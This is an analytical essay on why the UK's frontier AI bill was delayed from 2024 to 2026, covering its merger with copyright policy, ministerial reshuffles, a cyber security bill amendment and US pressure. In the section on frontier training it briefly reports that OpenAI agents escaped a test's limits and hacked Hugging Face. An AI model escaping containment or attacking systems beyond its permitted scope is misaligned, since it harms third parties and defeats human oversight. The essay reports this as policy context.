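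## How copyright was joined to the frontier AI bill, and whether it caused the delay

Peter Kyle made the government's main promise on copyright on 22 May 2025, while asking MPs to reject the third version of Kidron's disclosure amendment. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he began by expressing regret that the copyright consultation had "collided" with the data bill, and that by naming a preferred option he had seemed to take a side before people felt listened to. He had thought an opt-out might bring creators and developers together, but now accepted that it would not. Ministers did not formally give up their preference for an opt-out until March 2026.

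Kyle offered MPs "a comprehensive set of legislative measures" in place of the amendment. Working groups from both industries would first look at transparency, licensing and technical standards, then he would propose a bill as soon as he could. By "comprehensive" he meant a single law that dealt with the whole copyright dispute. He did not mention the testing of frontier models.

Bayo Alaba, a Labour MP, asked when "the promised AI and IP Bill" would arrive. Kyle answered that the timetable was up to the King and the Leader of the House, the minister who manages the government's business in the Commons, and asked MPs to hear the urgency in his words. This was a proper answer, because by convention ministers do not announce the contents of a King's Speech in advance, but it gave no deadline for the bill. John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, predicted that creators would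 wait "another few years" for a law.

The promise helped to win over at least one peer. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had rebelled on 19 May, gave the government's commitment to deal with AI and copyright together as one of his three reasons for backing it on 4 June. Westminster Brief records that he expected ministers to legislate "as quickly as possible" and to base the law on transparency. He also offered to help hold them to it. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, was less trusting. She said that in her 15 years in the Lords, ministers had often assured her that they would make changes later but never did.

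### One bill for two subjects

By then the frontier AI bill was already late. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they did not expect to publish it before the summer, because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Lord Russell of Liverpool quoted the passage in the debate of 4 June and urged ministers to be open about the dilemma it created for them.

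Three days after that debate, the Guardian reported that Kyle now planned one AI bill covering both safety and copyright. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which people in government thought might come in May 2026, so the delay would be at least a year. A government source told the paper that the bill could be used to resolve the copyright dispute.

The plan made some sense because Kyle needed a bill to keep his promise, and Labour had already committed itself to one on AI. Peers had also just spent months trying to add a disclosure duty to a bill about other subjects, including digital identity and underground pipes. They would probably have tried again with a bill about AI companies, even if ministers had left copyright out of it.

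A bill goes to Parliament as a whole, so it can't be introduced until every part is ready. The original plan needed only a few clauses to make the existing testing agreements binding. The copyright part required officials to work through the consultation replies, assess the economic effects of each option and publish proposals. Once both were in the same bill, the testing duty had to wait for this work to finish, even if ministers had already agreed on how the duty should operate.

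Joining them would also have made the bill harder to pass. Amendments have to be relevant to a bill's subject, so the wider the subject, the more Parliament can add. A narrow bill on testing models for dangerous abilities would have left little room for amendments on music licensing. In a bill on both subjects, record companies would have had good reason to oppose the copyright clauses and no particular interest in passing the safety clauses quickly. AI developers unhappy about a disclosure duty could have lobbied against the same bill. The comprehensive AI bill never reached Parliament, so nobody knows how hard it would have been to pass, but the data bill gives some idea.

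### From Kyle to Burnham

Kyle had given MPs his "personal commitment" to resolve the dispute quickly, but he left the technology department less than four months later, in September 2025. In May he had turned down a request for interim powers over AI companies, partly because his successors might use them in "vastly different ways". A promise of a future bill depended even more on his successors.

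His replacement, Liz Kendall, kept the working groups going. In her statement of 15 December, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (UK Parliament, 2025), she told MPs that she was following the steps set out in the data act. There were now four groups, covering technical standards and control, transparency, licensing, and wider support for creatives. She had also met MPs in October and peers in November.

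The government was no longer in a hurry to legislate, though. Kyle had spoken of giving both industries certainty in law "in the most rapid fashion possible". In December 2025 an MP asked whether the government would regulate the commercial use of copyright material by generative AI. Ian Murray, then a minister in Kendall's department, replied in January that the priority was "to get this right - not legislate prematurely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2026).

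In March Kendall and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, explained the new position to the Commons culture committee. They would not decide whether to legislate until they had more evidence on licensing markets, developments abroad and copyright cases in the courts, according to Beyond the Vote. It was reasonable to want this evidence, but the ministers did not say how much would be enough, and there are always new licensing deals and court cases to consider.

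The same month, the Financial Times reported that no AI bill was expected in the King's Speech, and the speech on 13 May 2026 did not include one. The comprehensive bill had missed the first session ministers had planned it for, and they did not revive the short bill it was meant to replace.

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer and abolished the technology department. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, with the right to attend cabinet. His post was split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Murray became minister for the creative industries at the culture department, whose name now included "Digital".

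Copyright got little attention in the new arrangement. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed 10,000 signatures, asked the government to legally require developers to disclose the works they train on. In its reply on 27 August, the government said only that it would look at best practice on input transparency, as part of a review it had announced in March.

On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, which the government had planned for that summer. She wanted answers by 30 October. Seventeen months before her letter, the technology secretary had personally promised to report regularly to the House on AI and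 copyright.

### The claim that frontier training is already illegal

Meanwhile, the case for a frontier AI law was getting stronger. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan about the incident in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and whether he still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

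He sounded much less open to a new law at Labour's conference that month. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human abilities. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's leading chatbots. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

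John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed, but licensing enough material is difficult and expensive. A company that trains on other people's material without a licence risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, said he knew of no leading case on training with copyright material.

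The argument has a bigger problem, which would remain even if Narayan had the law right. The frontier AI bill was about what powerful models can do, and people in Britain use models that companies have trained elsewhere. UK copyright law does not stop a developer from training a model in California and offering it to British customers. Paying for the training data also does not make a model safer. A company that licensed every book and photograph it used could still build a system that helps people write malicious software.

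The claim was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's policy. Narayan told the same conference audience that he wanted more computing power so that Britain could build some AI capability of its own. Ministers had proposed the opt-out exception in 2024 because they thought copyright law was keeping developers away, and Narayan was now presenting that same obstacle as a safety measure. If a later government removed it to attract investment or settle the dispute with developers, the supposed ban would go too, leaving no frontier law in place.

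### The cyber bill and Reynolds's refusal

The government did seek some new powers over AI companies that autumn in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and their suppliers. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would look at using the bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems escaping human control. Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

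A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as finding out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later in regulations, after consulting the industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company relies on an AI model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so come under the bill. Smith also objected that the government had introduced such a large power at the last main stage for amendments, leaving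 Parliament very little time to examine it.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause can have a limited purpose and still be broadly worded, and much would depend on the regulations. Even on Smith's reading, the clause is a security measure tied to essential services, and so is narrower than Labour's original plan, which would have covered the leading developers regardless of who their customers were. The bill was not yet law in early December. MPs had considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and it was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

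Smith's complaint about the late amendment was similar to an argument Kyle made in 2025, when he told MPs that ministers could not settle AI and copyright through amendments to a bill "never intended to do such a thing". The amendment Smith complained about came from Kyle's colleagues, who were adding AI powers to a cyber security bill that was almost finished.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which contained a much longer list of gaps. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release or hear about an incident. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of any legal power to get access to models or halt their deployment. Copyright was not on the list. The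 MPs treated frontier safety as a separate subject, as the government had in 2024.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that Britain risked regulating and then losing access to the most advanced models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which had been the core of the short bill. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

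### How much of the delay copyright explains

Copyright is most likely to have caused the delay between June 2025 and the King's Speech of May 2026. The Guardian reported the merger and the new delay together. The data act then gave ministers until March 2026 to publish their copyright proposals, and they could hardly have introduced a bill on the subject before that. In March they put off the decision, which left the comprehensive bill without a policy on copyright, half of its subject. That may well be why the bill was left out of the speech.

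Copyright does not explain the bill's initial delay. Ministers had already missed their Christmas target by February 2025, when the copyright consultation was still open and the Lords had voted only once on Kidron's proposals. The reason reported at the time was that ministers wanted to align with Washington.

The copyright dispute is also a poor explanation for what happened after March 2026. Ministers had dropped the opt-out and decided against any early copyright law, so they had no copyright legislation to wait for before introducing the frontier AI bill. A government that wanted the bill could have separated the two subjects again and gone back to the short version, but neither Kendall nor Burnham's ministers did so. The October clause shows that ministers could propose new powers over AI companies without settling copyright first.

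Concern about the United States fits the dates better. It was the reported reason for the first delay, and Reynolds cited a version of the same concern when he refused a law almost two years later. But a government determined to avoid any friction with American companies would not have proposed the cyber clause. Ministers seem to have been willing to take powers over those companies to protect hospitals and power supplies, but not to make testing a general condition of releasing a model.

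Their fear had some basis, though the public evidence for it is thin. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused the British delays. The EU's stricter rules may partly explain its higher figure, but the two markets differ in other ways. The figures also concern releases to customers and do not cover AISI's early access, which developers grant by choice and could withdraw. This dependence on developers' consent is a real weakness in the British position and the committee's main argument for making access a legal right.

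Britain's hope of attracting investment is hard to separate from the American explanation, because many of the companies it wanted to attract were American. Kyle told MPs in May 2025 that there was "an investment battle for Britain", and ministers had worried since at least that February that regulation would deter AI companies. This would have been a reason to move slowly on the frontier AI bill even without the copyright dispute.

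Changes of minister and department explain more about copyright than about frontier AI. Kyle had made his promise personally, and once his department no longer existed, even a committee chair could not tell who was responsible for keeping it. On frontier AI, by contrast, the changes created a minister for the subject who attended cabinet, and he argued against a bill.

Copyright therefore probably accounts for less than half of the two years between the original target of Christmas 2024 and December 2026. Its share may be smaller still, because the merger also gave ministers who were nervous about the American reaction a respectable reason to wait. The estimate is rough, since the account of the merger comes largely from anonymous sources and the government never published a draft of either bill. Without the merger, the short bill could have reached Parliament in the second half of 2025,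 but only if ministers had first stopped worrying about the American reaction, and nothing they said or did that year suggests they had.
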